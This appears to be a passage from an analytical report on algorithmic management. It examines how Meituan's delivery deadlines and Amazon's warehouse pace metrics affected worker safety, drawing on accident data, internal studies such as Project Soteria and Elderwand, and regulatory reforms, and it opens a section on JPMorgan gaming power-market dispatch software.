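The loop also depends on riders delivering well before the deadline. The late penalty gave them one reason to do so. Four riders interviewed for *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers* (2022) also believed that quick, punctual riders get more orders, and the paper's data partly supported this.

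Riders' false reports could make the deadlines shrink faster. Some riders told Renwu that they marked meals as delivered while still queuing for a lift, risking a 500-yuan fine if the customer complained. If those false times reach the training data, the model learns from delivery times that even the most reckless riding could not achieve.

### Learning, orders from above, or better routing

Caixin's *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants' Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020) describes a vicious cycle in which riders race to meet a deadline and then get a shorter one. This is plausible, but no outsider seems to have tested it on the platforms' own logs.

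Jin's account suggests that managers made the largest cuts to delivery times. He received three "speed up" notices from Meituan between 2016 and 2019. Learned estimates would normally change by different amounts on different routes and at different hours, so a maximum that goes from 60 to 45 to 38 minutes looks like company policy. Meituan also had good reason to want speed. In 2016 its founder, Wang Xing, was already advertising typical deliveries within 28 minutes. In 2019, according to Caixin, riders cost the company 41 billion yuan, about three-quarters of its delivery revenue. Restaurants also pressed for faster delivery, and could switch to another station if riders arrived slowly. Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who interviewed the developers, concluded that programmers carry out rules that the platform makes.

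Learning better explains the smaller, unannounced cuts, such as the two-minute cut in Beijing in 2019. But a manager could also have ordered that cut, and managers may have based the big cuts on data from riders who were already speeding.

Part of the improvement probably came from real gains in efficiency. More orders in each neighbourhood mean shorter trips and better batches, which could explain some of the fall in average delivery times. Meituan credited its 2019 profits partly to denser orders and better dispatch. But denser orders do much less to explain a shorter time limit for a fixed 3 km, since they don't make scooters faster.

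Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by looking at cities where police suddenly enforced traffic law more strictly. If the deadlines come from learning, they should lengthen over the following months without any instruction from managers.

Whatever the mix, the controller mostly benefited its operator at the expense of riders and other people on the road. Meituan got the fast, cheap deliveries it wanted. People inside the system knew that this speed required dangerous riding. One Meituan station manager told Renwu that during safety training he admitted to riders that riding against traffic was unavoidable, and asked them to watch the road. Riders could see the danger but couldn't change the deadline, and their managers mostly passed the pressure on to them.

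### What the accident figures can show

Renwu cites police figures of roughly one delivery-rider casualty every two days in Shanghai in the first half of 2017, and 196 accidents with 155 casualties in Chengdu in 2018. For Shanghai in the first half of 2019, Caixin reports 325 accidents that killed five people and injured 324. That count includes parcel couriers, but Meituan and Ele.me riders each accounted for about a third of the accidents, together more than one a day.

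The toll in Shanghai therefore seems to have at least doubled in two years, while deadlines were getting shorter. But the numbers of riders and orders were also growing quickly, and the two casualty counts may not cover the same kinds of courier. The figures show that the work was dangerous, but working out how much of the danger came from the deadlines would require accident rates per kilometre and a comparison with riders who had longer deadlines in the same city and weather.

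Peer-reviewed research only partly fills this gap. Xu, Ru and colleagues (2026) reviewed 47 sources in *Occupational injuries and health risks among food delivery riders in China* and concluded that risky riding is partly a response to deadlines, income pressure and fatigue. In a Hangzhou study they reviewed, riders took risks mainly because of money and time limits, even though they knew a crash was likely. In a Guangzhou study, the median rider worked 63 hours a week, so fatigue could cause many of the same accidents. Most of the studies surveyed riders once and relied on self-reports, and Xu and colleagues call for research that follows riders over time or tests a change in the rules.

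*From algorithmic efficiency to cascading health burdens*, a text-mining study of what riders write, found that running red lights was one of the most prominent topics, and that many riders said they would stop breaking the rules if they had enough time. These riders are describing the trade-off that the penalties created, though people also tend to blame their employer for their own violations.

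### Extra minutes, new rules and limits on work

Before 2020 the platforms' safety measures mostly targeted riders' behaviour. Meituan's app played safety videos at random moments and blocked new orders until the video finished. A rider who stopped at the roadside to watch one was hit by a speeding bicycle.

The day after Renwu's article appeared, Meituan promised riders eight more minutes per delivery and longer deadlines in bad weather. Ele.me added a button that let customers offer five or ten extra minutes, and many people accused it of passing the responsibility to customers.

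The effect of the extra eight minutes depends on how the program applies them. In the invented example, the deadline had fallen to 31 minutes. A single increase of eight would raise it to 39, and at three minutes a round the gain would be gone within three rounds. If the program instead added eight minutes to every new estimate, the deadline would climb to 48 and stay there, and riders could keep their five-minute margin without breaking any rule. It is unclear which Meituan did. A year later, riders told Seow and Zhang (2021) that they were still risking their lives to avoid late penalties, and one complained that his delivery time included the restaurant's cooking time.

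The Chinese government stepped in gradually. In July 2021 seven agencies urged platforms to relax deadlines and guarantee riders at least the minimum wage. Meituan responded by adding time for holiday surges, extreme weather and slow restaurants, and began showing customers a range of arrival times instead of an exact one. National guidelines published in April 2026 go further by requiring platforms to hear from unions and worker representatives when they change the rules on order allocation, pricing or delivery-time estimates, according to Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026). Meituan has also published 11 rounds of explanations of its algorithms. These are useful but don't amount to an audit. For example, riders can learn from them that the deadline is the longest of four estimates, but not whether all four have been getting shorter.

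Some of the changes correct the controller's data. In *Ease the 'Electronic Whip' on Couriers* (Li, 2025), Che Zhenyu, a Taobao Flash rider in Shanghai, says the app used to send him against the traffic but no longer does. Another rider told Xinhua that during heavy rain in Tianjin, orders that normally allowed 30 minutes allowed about 50 (*From deadlines to rest stops*, 2026).

Other changes are constraints. In *Delivery platform reforms prioritize riders' safety over speed* (Ji, 2026), a veteran Meituan rider in Beijing says the system now gives him at most six or seven orders at a time, down from twelve. That should help a good deal if station managers can no longer override it. Suzhou, a large city near Shanghai, announced in July 2026 that the apps would tell riders to rest after four hours of continuous work and log them off after twelve. If each platform counts hours separately, a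 rider could presumably get around the limit by using two apps.

### Do riders still pay for being late?

On the two largest platforms in mainland China, riders no longer lose cash for late orders. Meituan began ending the fines for station riders in 2022 and for gig riders in the city of Quanzhou in December 2024. In August 2025 it promised to abolish them everywhere by the end of the year. Reports differ on when the fines ended. Ji dates their removal to early 2026, but in September 2026 Xinhua, citing the internet regulator, still described penalties as "reduced or removed". On 26 November the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, the official union body, announced that Meituan and Taobao Flash had abolished late deductions completely. 甬派, a news service in Ningbo, reported the announcement in *算法治理落地！美团、淘宝闪购全面取消超时扣款* (2026).

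Some smaller platforms have not gone as far. *企业与骑手坐下来谈 超时扣款能“挣”回来* (郭, 2026) reports that SF Intra-city still deducted money for late orders in July 2026, though riders could earn it back by completing set tasks. The online retailer JD.com began replacing fines with points in 25 cities in October 2025. A JD rider in Beijing told 北京日报 (*红灯停表”让守规矩的骑手不再“吃亏*, 2026) that penalties still start once an order is more than seven minutes late.

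Lateness can still reduce a rider's income indirectly. Meituan replaced late fines with the Anzhun card, a points system. Riders gain points for punctual orders and lose them for late ones, and those who fall too low have to take training or stop receiving orders for a while. Taobao Flash deducts at most two points per late order and pays bonuses to riders with high scores. 秦 (2026) welcomes the reform in *为平台取消超时罚款叫好* but notes that punctuality still affects a rider's priority for orders and the size of rewards. Stations also have on-time targets, and a rider told state radio in July that missing them could affect his pay.

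Points are still an improvement on fines, which took 7 to 15 percent of riders' monthly income according to an industry white paper that iChongqing cites. They also weaken the loop, because riders need a smaller margin when a single late minute no longer costs them half a fee. In the invented example, a margin of two minutes instead of five would stop the deadline from shrinking.

In some pilot cities, the share of late orders rose by only about 0.8 percent after fines ended, and complaints fell by 12 percent, according to 甬派. The platforms can fairly call this good news for customers, but the implications for safety are less clear. If riders had been speeding to avoid fines, and deadlines had stayed the same, ending the fines should have made noticeably more orders late. Perhaps riders were already slowing down because deadlines were longer, or perhaps they feel almost as much pressure from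 points as they did from fines.

Evidence from Suzhou supports the more pessimistic reading. The city has 65,000 to 70,000 delivery riders, and in the first half of 2026 police recorded 65,300 traffic violations and more than 6,800 accidents involving them. By then, most fines for late deliveries had ended. In a July 2026 state radio report, 中国之声's *全国首创！江苏苏州外卖骑手等红灯不计入配送时间*, some riders said that more than half their orders would be late if they stopped at every red light.

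### Stopping the clock at red lights

The most direct change to deadlines began in Suzhou on 31 July 2026, when Meituan started extending them by the time riders spend at red lights. The pilot covered about 1,100 junctions. Parts of Beijing followed in August, as did all 4,253 junctions with traffic lights in Wuxi. Taobao Flash introduced its own version in other parts of Suzhou and in Qingdao. Riders had first suggested the idea to Meituan in 2022.

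Sixth Tone's *China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights* (2026) describes a test in which delivery countdowns pause while riders wait at red lights. The traffic police supply live signal data, which Meituan combines with the rider's position, direction and route to calculate how long the rider waited. The wait extends the deadline for every order the rider is carrying. One Suzhou rider waited 2 minutes 9 seconds during her first order and had gained four minutes by the time she finished her second.

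Meituan's deadlines already included an average allowance for red lights, but every rider got it, including those who didn't stop. Running a 90-second light therefore saved a rider 90 seconds. Now only riders who stop get those 90 seconds added to their deadline, so running the light no longer helps to meet it. If riders respond by stopping, the log will also fill with lawful trips, and red-light running should no longer shorten future deadlines.

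Riders still have a reason to hurry because they earn more when they deliver more orders. In 紫牛新闻's *美团骑手恳谈会在苏州举办， “红灯停表”上线20天，闯红灯率显著下降* (2026), Teng Lei, who has worked at a Suzhou station for ten years, admitted that he used to run red lights partly to fit in extra orders, but said he now does it much less. Other experienced riders complained that they get the extra time for red lights only if the app's navigation is on, and they rarely need navigation. Meituan replied that without a planned route it can't tell whether a rider is waiting for the light or just hesitating at a junction.

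Police compared roughly the first month of the scheme with an equally long period before it. Red-light violations by riders in urban Suzhou fell by 27.5 percent and accidents involving riders fell by 12.4 percent, according to the state broadcaster's report *缓解骑手“时间焦虑” 外卖“红灯停表”试点满月成效显著* (央视新闻, 2026). At Teng's station, red-light running fell by 20.9 percent from the previous month.

These are the best available figures on whether any of the reforms reduced accidents, and they are encouraging. The city as a whole had been recording about 1,100 rider accidents a month, so a fall of 12 percent is probably more than chance. But the comparison has no control group, and weather and traffic change from month to month. Suzhou also introduced rewards for riders without violations in the same package, and everybody knew that police and journalists were watching. Wuxi started 17 days after Suzhou, so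 police could have run a better test by comparing the two cities during that gap.

The pause also covers only one kind of delay, so riders who lose ten minutes to a slow kitchen or a locked gate may still try to make up the time on the road. Among other changes, the platforms have promised to assume an average speed of no more than 15 km/h when they estimate arrival times for customers. The estimate for a 3 km trip would then include at least 12 minutes of riding, however fast past riders covered the distance. A similar limit on the riders' own deadlines would stop the program from using past speeding to shorten them.

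### The strikes at Keeta

In Hong Kong, where the mainland's platform rules don't apply, Meituan runs a delivery service called Keeta. It launched there in 2023 and became the largest platform within a year. Riders went on strike repeatedly in May 2025, with around 270 taking part in one strike. According to Global Voices, average pay had fallen from 60 to 50 Hong Kong dollars for a long delivery and from 50 to 30–40 for a shorter one. A scheme called K Go gave riders priority for orders if they accepted 20 to 30 percent less pay.

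One rider, Khan, said his time limit had dropped from 20 minutes to 10, and that he still lost part of the fee when he was late. He had spent 20 days in hospital that March after a crash he blamed on an alert that made riders compete for new orders on their phones, often while driving. The strikers demanded an end to K Go and the alerts, higher pay and employment contracts. The Hong Kong government set up a liaison group with platforms and workers' representatives and promised new regulations.

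By August 2025, Meituan was testing a points system in place of fines for late deliveries in 22 mainland cities. It had the software to stop docking Keeta riders' pay for lateness in Hong Kong, but the pressure from regulators and unions that had pushed it to change on the mainland was much weaker there.

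## Amazon warehouses: work pace, injuries and robot traffic

In Amazon's robotic warehouses, flat robots slide under tall shelving units called pods, lift them and carry them to workers at workstations. The workers take out items that customers have ordered (picking) or put new stock in (stowing). When a worker finishes with a pod, the robot takes it away and another arrives, often immediately.

Software affects a worker's pace by deciding how soon the next pod comes and by measuring how quickly the worker deals with it. Much of what outsiders know about the measuring comes from *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the Senate HELP Committee's majority staff under Senator Bernie Sanders. The staff interviewed 135 workers who had answered a call for information, and got 285 documents from Amazon. Amazon rejects most of the report's conclusions.

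### Bringing the shelves to the people

Barnhart, Jacquillat and Schmid (2024), in *Robotic warehousing operations*, describe an optimization model that they developed with Amazon Robotics. The model assigns each order to a workstation, chooses which pod will supply each item, and schedules the trips. Each item sits in several pods, so there are many possible plans, but all the items in an order have to reach the same workstation. The objective is

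$$\max \sum_{m,i,p,w} x_{impwT}$$

Here $x_{impwT}$ is 1 if the worker at workstation $w$ has picked item $i$ for order $m$ from pod $p$ by the end of the plan. The sum is therefore the number of items workers pick during the plan, which here covers 15 minutes.

One constraint limits how many pods can cross each intersection at once. The model doesn't plan exact routes, so it spreads each trip over all its shortest paths. If nine of a trip's 20 shortest paths cross an intersection at a given moment, the trip counts as 0.45 of a pod there. Two other constraints concern people. The time a worker needs to handle pods and pick items can't exceed the time available, and no workstation can have more than four open orders. An order is open from its first pick to its last.

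Planning the work of a full-sized warehouse with 20 workstations and 3,360 pods involves nearly 23 million yes-or-no variables and more than 120 million constraints, far too many for standard solvers. Barnhart and colleagues therefore improve the plan one small piece at a time. Each piece covers at most 20 orders and two or three minutes, and the rest of the plan stays fixed. A machine-learning model predicts which pieces have the most room for improvement. In computer experiments on medium-sized warehouses, this method increased the number of items picked by 4 to 14 percent compared with other ways of choosing the pieces. The experiments don't show how much Amazon would gain over the software it already used.

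The limit on open orders, which Barnhart and colleagues describe as a proxy for human workload, is a weak measure of it. An order with a single item never counts as open, so someone who picks single-item orders for ten hours without a pause has no workload by this measure. The limit reduces how many orders a worker handles at once, but not how often the worker bends, reaches and lifts. The time constraint does not help much either, since it allows a worker to be busy every second.

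A better plan can even make the work harder. Much of the method's gain comes from picking several items from each pod. As an invented example, suppose a worker needs ten seconds to deal with each new pod and ten more for each item.

| Items picked from each pod | Seconds per pod | Items per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 180 |
| 3 | 40 | 270 |

The worker now makes 50 percent more picks an hour, although nobody has raised a target. The planner treats the time between pods as waste, but that was when the worker could rest.

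### Forecasting robot traffic

*DEEPFLEET* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, introduces four AI models that predict how warehouse robots will move. Amazon trained them on records from its warehouses, which have hundreds of thousands of robots. The records cover each robot's position, heading, destination and load, and include a map of the floor.

Amazon tested the models by having them forecast 60 seconds of movement on seven floors, using data it had kept out of training. One test was whether they predicted the right amount of congestion, which Amazon defines as

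$$\text{delay} = \frac{t_{\text{total}} - t_{\text{free}}}{t_{\text{total}}}$$

where $t_{\text{free}}$ is how long the trips would take if robots could pass through each other. If trips take 100 seconds and would otherwise take 80, the delay is 20 percent. The best model, which looks at each robot and its nearest neighbours, misjudged this share by only 3.4 percent, though its predicted positions were off by nearly nine metres on average. A model that treats the floor as an image was off by 187 percent, despite being nine times as large.

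DeepFleet's models forecast robots' movements but don't direct them. Amazon wants to use the models for congestion forecasting, routing and rescheduling. None of the models' listed inputs describes a person. The models treat a workstation as a point on the map where robots stop, so a worker's exhaustion could presumably appear only as robots waiting longer there.

Some of Amazon's other software does account for physical strain on workers. Amazon says its algorithms direct workers to pick and stow items between mid-thigh and shoulder height, and that this has reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by an average of 5 percent and on the shoulder by 7 percent. This makes each movement easier but doesn't limit how many movements a worker makes.

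### Rate, takt time and idle time

Amazon tracks workers with three main measures.

| Measure | What it counts | Examples that workers gave the committee |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | Tasks per hour | Up to 350 items stowed, 450 picked, or 600 small packages sealed |
| Takt time | Average seconds between scans | Targets of 7 and 13 seconds |
| Unknown idle time | Time without recorded work or an accepted reason | See the case below |

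Sealing 600 packages an hour means sealing one every six seconds, or 5,400 in a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks. Takt time also leaves workers little time to pause. The worker with a 13-second target said that stretching, using the toilet and dealing with a broken machine all counted against his average. To make up for a five-minute toilet break within the hour, he would have to average under 12 seconds for the other 55 minutes.

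In a December 2023 case in Amazon's records, a worker with 48 minutes of idle time told a manager that it came from several trips to the toilet. The manager excused 14 minutes and issued a written warning for the other 34.

Amazon used to count any unplanned gap of five minutes or more between scans as "time off task". Engadget's *Senate probe* links a 2021 change in this policy to a Washington Post report on serious injuries among Amazon's workers. Under the current rules, logged-off time counts as idle time only if a worker accumulates at least 30 minutes of it without a valid reason. More than an hour of idle time in a shift counts as time off task.

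Each week, Amazon compares workers' speed with that of others who do the same job in the same building. The slowest 5 percent may face discipline, and repeated discipline leads to dismissal, though Amazon told the committee that it dismisses very few people this way. In 2020, Amazon disciplined these workers only if they also worked at half the expected rate or less. This rule is a substantial safeguard, because a worker with an expected rate of 300 would not be disciplined for working at 160. The committee could not establish whether the rule still applies.

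Amazon says its expectations are reasonable because they reflect what the team at a site achieves in a given week, adjusted for the season. This protects workers from targets that head office invents. But somebody is always in the slowest 5 percent, however fast the team works, and expectations rise when colleagues speed up, including any who do so by skipping safety steps. Meituan's delivery deadlines may have shrunk in a similar way, because riders broke traffic rules.

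Many workstations also have games in which workers advance by working faster and can compete with colleagues across the country. Amazon says the games are voluntary and not meant to speed people up. But a low-level manager showed the committee an internal auditing tool, according to which players become 20 percent more productive over time. Some warehouses also gave prizes for speed, which Amazon's written policy forbids. One worker said the games relieved the monotony but had taken a serious toll on her body.

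### Why speed displaces safe lifting

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in a 1991 paper on "multitask" work why measuring speed can make people less careful. A worker divides effort between several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. The more the employer rewards a measured task, the more effort the worker shifts to it from the others. An employer who cares about both measured and unmeasured tasks may therefore do better with weak incentives, such as a fixed wage, even though workers then produce less of what is easy to count.

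Suppose a worker can pick 300 items an hour, one every 12 seconds, and 20 of the items are heavy. Asking a colleague to help with a heavy item takes an extra 30 seconds, enough time for 2.5 ordinary picks.

| Heavy items lifted safely | Items picked per hour |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 4 | 290 |
| 10 | 275 |
| 20 | 250 |

With a target of 290, the worker can afford four safe lifts an hour and has to take a chance on the other 16.

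Suppose each pick is worth 50 cents to Amazon, and each unsafe lift has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an injury that costs $20,000 in total. A safe lift gives up $1.25 of output but avoids $2 of expected harm, so it is worth doing. But the rate counts only items, so lifting safely only lowers a worker's rate.

Whether this is a mistake for Amazon depends on who pays for the injury. If Amazon pays the full $20,000, the target is a bad proxy, and Amazon should want to fix it. If Amazon pays half and the worker bears the rest in pain and lost earnings, the target benefits Amazon at the worker's expense, because each unsafe lift costs Amazon $1, less than the $1.25 it would lose on a safe one.

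Some workers told the committee that they hadn't used ladders properly or hadn't asked for help with heavy items, as this argument predicts. We can't tell from these accounts how common the problem is, and Amazon points out that the committee spoke to 135 people out of more than 800,000. But Amazon has far better data on the question, and its own researchers have studied it.

### Project Soteria

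In March 2020, as the pandemic began, Amazon stopped monitoring work rates and disciplining people for being slow. It also gave workers unlimited unpaid time off until May. Injury rates fell to 40 percent below their 2019 levels. Amazon set up Project Soteria to find out why they had fallen and how to keep them low.

The team analysed more than 4 million data points on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks, and tested 42 possible causes. Injuries rose with the number of items a worker handled per hour, the total weight lifted and the volume of orders at the site. Pausing speed discipline and giving people more time off both seemed to reduce them. According to the Senate HELP Committee, the team made these proposals over the next two years:

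| Proposal | Soteria's evidence | What Amazon did |
|---|---|---|
| Keep speed discipline paused | At some sites, a worker's injury risk doubled after a first warning for speed | Rejected it |
| Test more flexible time off | Each extra 15 hours went with a 15 percent lower chance of a reported injury | Apparently rejected it |
| Discipline the slowest 3 percent instead of 5 | The same evidence on warnings | Adopted it in October 2020, later went back to 5 |
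| Move pickers to another job for at least a quarter of the shift | Muscle, nerve and joint injuries halved in a pilot at one warehouse | Says it uses some job rotation, but gave no evidence that it adopted this programme |
| Leave 10 to 15 seconds between pods | At robotic sites, higher rates went with more injuries | Rejected it |

According to an August 2020 Soteria document, senior leaders wanted ways to reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity". The team worked out how pickers could go from 282 items an hour to 341 without more injuries. Doing so would have required full staffing, over 600 percent more unpaid time off and far more warnings for slow work, even though the same document linked such warnings to injuries. The committee found no sign that Amazon tried this.

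The rotation pilot suggests that safety and speed may conflict less than the leaders feared. Pickers' average rate fell from 300 to 260 at first, but by the end of the pilot it was higher than at the start.

Adding a gap between pods would have been the simplest change, because the software already decides when pods arrive. In the invented example with three items per pod, a ten-second gap would increase the time per pod from 40 seconds to 50 and cut the worker's rate from 270 items an hour to 216.

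Amazon instead asked another internal team, Core AI, to check Soteria's work. Using later data, Core AI found that faster workers had fewer injuries. Those who averaged 250 items an hour had roughly half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. Core AI suggested that some workers are both slower and more prone to injury, which it called "frailty". It advised against the gaps and proposed holding short health and safety meetings for new hires every two weeks instead of every four. Amazon tried the more frequent meetings and concluded that they reduced injuries.

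Core AI's finding doesn't settle Soteria's main question. Experienced, fit workers may well be both faster and safer than average but could still get hurt more often when the software pushes them harder. Core AI couldn't follow individuals over time, so workers who had slowed down because they were already in pain would also have made slow work look dangerous. It also had no data on workers' targets, and acknowledged that people with high targets might rush and injure themselves.

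Soteria's evidence has similar weaknesses. A worker with a sore back might slow down, get a warning and only then report the injury, so the warning would seem to have caused the injury. The pandemic also changed staffing and orders at the same time as the rules changed, and people with unlimited time off may have stayed at home with an ache instead of reporting it. Austin Nichols, an economist on the Core AI team, testified that Soteria had not properly controlled for such factors. The rotation pilot is stronger evidence because Amazon changed the work and watched what happened, but it covered only one warehouse for about three months.

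Amazon could have settled much of this by having its software add gaps at randomly chosen workstations on randomly chosen days and then comparing injuries. Amazon can treat neighbouring workstations differently, whereas Uber can't easily test a pricing rule on half the drivers in a city. Amazon cancelled the proposed pilot of the gaps on Core AI's advice.

### Project Elderwand

Project Elderwand, which began around 2021, studied how many items a picker at a robotic site can handle before the risk of a back injury becomes too high. It set an upper limit of 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour after breaks. Pickers averaged 2,398 items a shift, and at some sites they exceeded 3,000.

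The team estimated that keeping to the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders (injuries to muscles, nerves, tendons and joints) by 19.1 percent. This estimate looks doubtful. Going from 2,398 items to 1,940 is also a 19.1 percent cut, so the team seems to have assumed that risk falls in proportion to picks. Elderwand also found that each additional 100 items raises injury risk by 0.7 to 0.9 percent. At that rate, the limit would reduce risk by only about 3 or 4 percent, though the two figures may refer to different kinds of injury.

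A limit like this would be easy to add to a planning model such as Barnhart and colleagues'. For a 15-minute plan, it would be

$$\sum_{m,i,p} x_{impwT} \le 54 \quad \text{for every workstation } w$$

It would also be expensive, because Amazon would need about 24 percent more picking shifts to handle the same number of items. That expense would be hard to justify for a benefit of 3 or 4 percent, but it might not be for a benefit of 19 percent.

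Elderwand proposed enforcing the limit through an existing program that shows workers an hourly 30-second prompt to stretch or breathe. The program would stop giving work to anyone going too fast until they took a break. Amazon ran a small preliminary trial and dropped the idea.

Amazon says the trial tested whether forced breaks affected pace and injuries, and showed that they were ineffective. But according to Elderwand's own plan, the trial would be too small to measure any effect on injuries, and its purpose was to look for disruption to operations. An Amazon witness later testified that the breaks failed because the program couldn't enforce the limit with the way it sampled people's work. The trial therefore showed that this program didn't slow people down, but not whether slower work prevents back injuries. Amazon kept the hourly prompts, even though they had not reduced these injuries,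 according to an internal document.

Soteria and Elderwand make it harder to regard the injuries as an oversight. Senior leaders saw evidence that slower work might be safer and rejected most of the proposed changes, at least partly to protect output. They may have had good reasons to doubt the evidence, but Core AI raised its doubts two years after the first refusals. Judging by the available documents, the controller mostly did what its operator wanted, in ways that harmed workers.

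### What happened to injury rates

Amazon's best argument is that its deliveries have become faster while its injury rates have fallen. It attributes the speed to keeping products closer to customers and having fewer steps between supplier and customer. Between 2019 and 2023, its US rate of recordable injuries (those that need more than basic first aid) fell by 28 percent, and its rate of injuries that cause someone to miss work fell by 75 percent.

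The committee's analysis of injuries per 100 full-time workers, based on data that Amazon files with the government, shows when the improvement happened:

| Year | Amazon warehouses | All US warehouses with 1,000 or more workers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 |

Almost all of the fall came in 2020, when Amazon paused speed discipline for about seven months. The rate then rose, and by 2023 it was only slightly below its 2020 level. This pattern fits Soteria's findings, but other effects of the pandemic could also explain it. Amazon's point about delivery speed is fair but limited. Faster delivery doesn't require people to work faster, so the two trends can't show whether a quicker pace at the workstation causes injuries.

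Amazon and the committee also disagree about which warehouses Amazon's injury rate should be compared with. Amazon prefers a comparison with large warehouses because its buildings in this category have 1,400 workers on average. The committee objects that only 168 of Amazon's 419 warehouses have more than 1,000 workers, and that Amazon employs nearly 80 percent of all workers in warehouses that big, so the benchmark mostly compares Amazon with itself. The 2023 injury rate for US warehouses of all sizes was 4.8, and warehouses that Amazon doesn't run had a little over half Amazon's rate. Amazon does better than the industry average in courier and express delivery, with a rate of 6.3 against 9.7.

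Amazon reported that its worldwide injury rate fell by more than 6 percent in 2024 and by another 14 percent in 2025, for a total improvement of 43 percent since 2019. Injuries that cause missed work also fell by 14 percent in 2025. Some of this may reflect a wider trend, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private industry nonfatal workplace injuries and illness down in 2025* reports a third consecutive annual decline across US private industry.

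Amazon promised in 2021 to halve its injury rate by 2025. *Failure to Deliver* (2025), a report by the union coalition Strategic Organizing Center, calculates that in 2024 the rate was more than 80 percent above that goal, and that serious injuries were nearly twice as common as at other warehouses. It also finds that 38 percent of Amazon's US workers were at sites where the injury rate had risen since 2023. Amazon's worldwide rate had fallen by less than half by 2025, even when measured from 2019, an unusually bad year.

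Work pace may affect injuries more at warehouses where robots bring the shelves to workers. According to the Senate HELP Committee, another internal Amazon study, from 2022, found a strong correlation between productivity and injuries at robotic warehouses, but little or none at several other kinds of site. The study team couldn't explain the difference, and an Amazon witness later called the analysis unreliable because it ignored factors such as how long people had worked there.

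The committee also doubts that Amazon records all its injuries. It found that first-aid staff at some warehouses delayed sending workers to doctors, which would keep some injuries out of the records. Amazon denies this and says a federal investigation of its record-keeping found only small clerical errors.

### Fines, quota laws and settlements

In December 2023 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million, largely over three indicators from workers' handheld scanners. One flagged items that a worker scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, which could suggest carelessness. The others flagged pauses of one to ten minutes and of more than ten minutes. The CNIL objected that such precise tracking could force workers to justify every short break, and that Amazon kept the data for too long. Amazon argued that it needed the indicators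 for safety, quality and efficiency, and challenged the fine in court.

A California law signed in 2021 regulates warehouse work quotas. According to Engadget, legislators drafted it in response to Amazon workers who said they skipped toilet breaks or risked injury to keep up. Employers must give warehouse workers a written description of any quota, and can't set quotas that prevent them from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety law. By late 2024, three other states had passed laws requiring employers to disclose quotas.

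In June 2024, California fined Amazon nearly $6 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed and said it has no fixed quotas. That defence is convenient, but rankings are a real difficulty for the law. If Amazon disciplines the slowest 5 percent, nobody knows until the week is over how many items a worker had to handle to avoid discipline. Disclosure works well for a fixed target, such as 300 items an hour, but much less well for a ranking. A legal maximum, like Elderwand's 1,940 items a shift, would avoid the problem because it doesn't depend on how fast anybody else works.

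Safety regulators have had less success in slowing the work. Washington state cited Amazon for ergonomic hazards and alleged in one citation that the company had wilfully put workers at risk. After six weeks of testimony, a judge threw out the citations and found that the state hadn't shown the pace to be hazardous. Amazon notes that the decision was upheld on appeal and that the judge heard testimony about Soteria's flaws. The ruling is a strong point in Amazon's favour, but it doesn't establish that the pace is safe.

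The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had recommended fewer repetitions and more breaks at several Amazon warehouses. In December 2024 it settled with Amazon, which agreed to pay $145,000 and take ergonomic measures across the company. According to Amazon, OSHA withdrew all but one of its ergonomic citations. The committee put Amazon's 2023 profit at $36.9 billion, so the penalty alone gave the company little reason to change.

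In August 2026, OSHA extended its warehouse inspection programme for five years, as Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Renews Warehouse Safety Emphasis Program and Expands Inspection Guidance* (2026) reports. Union members at a New York warehouse have also won a state investigation, according to the Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable*.

None of these cases has produced public evidence that the work has slowed down. Amazon publishes injury rates but not how many items people pick per hour, and Elderwand's average of 2,398 a shift is about five years old. Workers can see their own rates and sometimes their ranking, but only Amazon can compare pace with injuries across its warehouses. Workers also can't easily slow the pace themselves. Amazon bases its expectations on what each team achieves, so those expectations would fall only if most of the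 team slowed down together. Anyone who slowed down alone would risk falling into the bottom 5 percent.

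## JPMorgan and the power market: bids written to exploit the dispatch software

In much of the United States, power plant owners submit bids to a central program, which selects the cheapest combination of plants that meets demand. Between 2010 and 2012, a subsidiary of the bank JPMorgan Chase wrote bids that led the programs in California and the Midwest to select expensive plants and overpay them. This is participant gaming, like Uber drivers logging off together to trigger surge pricing, but it involved far more money.

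The fullest account is the order that settled the case, *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), issued by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates these markets. JPMorgan agreed to the facts in the order but neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules.

### Choosing the cheapest plants

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), a nonprofit, runs California's grid and its power market. MISO does the same for much of the Midwest. Each holds one auction for the next day's power and another shortly before delivery.

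A bid has two main parts. The owner names a lump sum $K_i$ for running plant $i$ for an hour at its lowest stable output, $m_i$, and a price $b_i$ for each megawatt-hour (MWh) above that. For a single hour, the program solves

$$\min_{u,p} \sum_i \big(K_i u_i + b_i\,(p_i - m_i u_i)\big)$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \sum_i p_i = D, \qquad m_i u_i \le p_i \le M_i u_i, \qquad |f_\ell(p)| \le F_\ell$$

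Here $u_i$ is 1 if plant $i$ runs and 0 if it doesn't, and $p_i$ is its output. The constraints require total output to equal demand $D$, the output of every running plant to stay between its minimum and its maximum $M_i$, and the flow $f_\ell$ on each power line to stay within its limit $F_\ell$. Real versions also cover a whole day and limit how quickly each plant can change its output.

Take three invented plants:

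| Plant | Lowest output if running | Highest output | Bid per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 MW | 300 MW | $20 |
| B | 0 MW | 250 MW | $35 |
| C | 100 MW | 200 MW | $50 |

If demand is 500 MW, A supplies 300 and B supplies 200, for a total of $13,000. One more MWh would come from B, so the market price is $35, and A gets $35 too. If the line from A to the city can carry only 260 MW, B has to supply 240 and the total rises to $13,600. The price is then $20 at A's end of the line and $35 in the city. Line limits like this one are why power prices differ between places.

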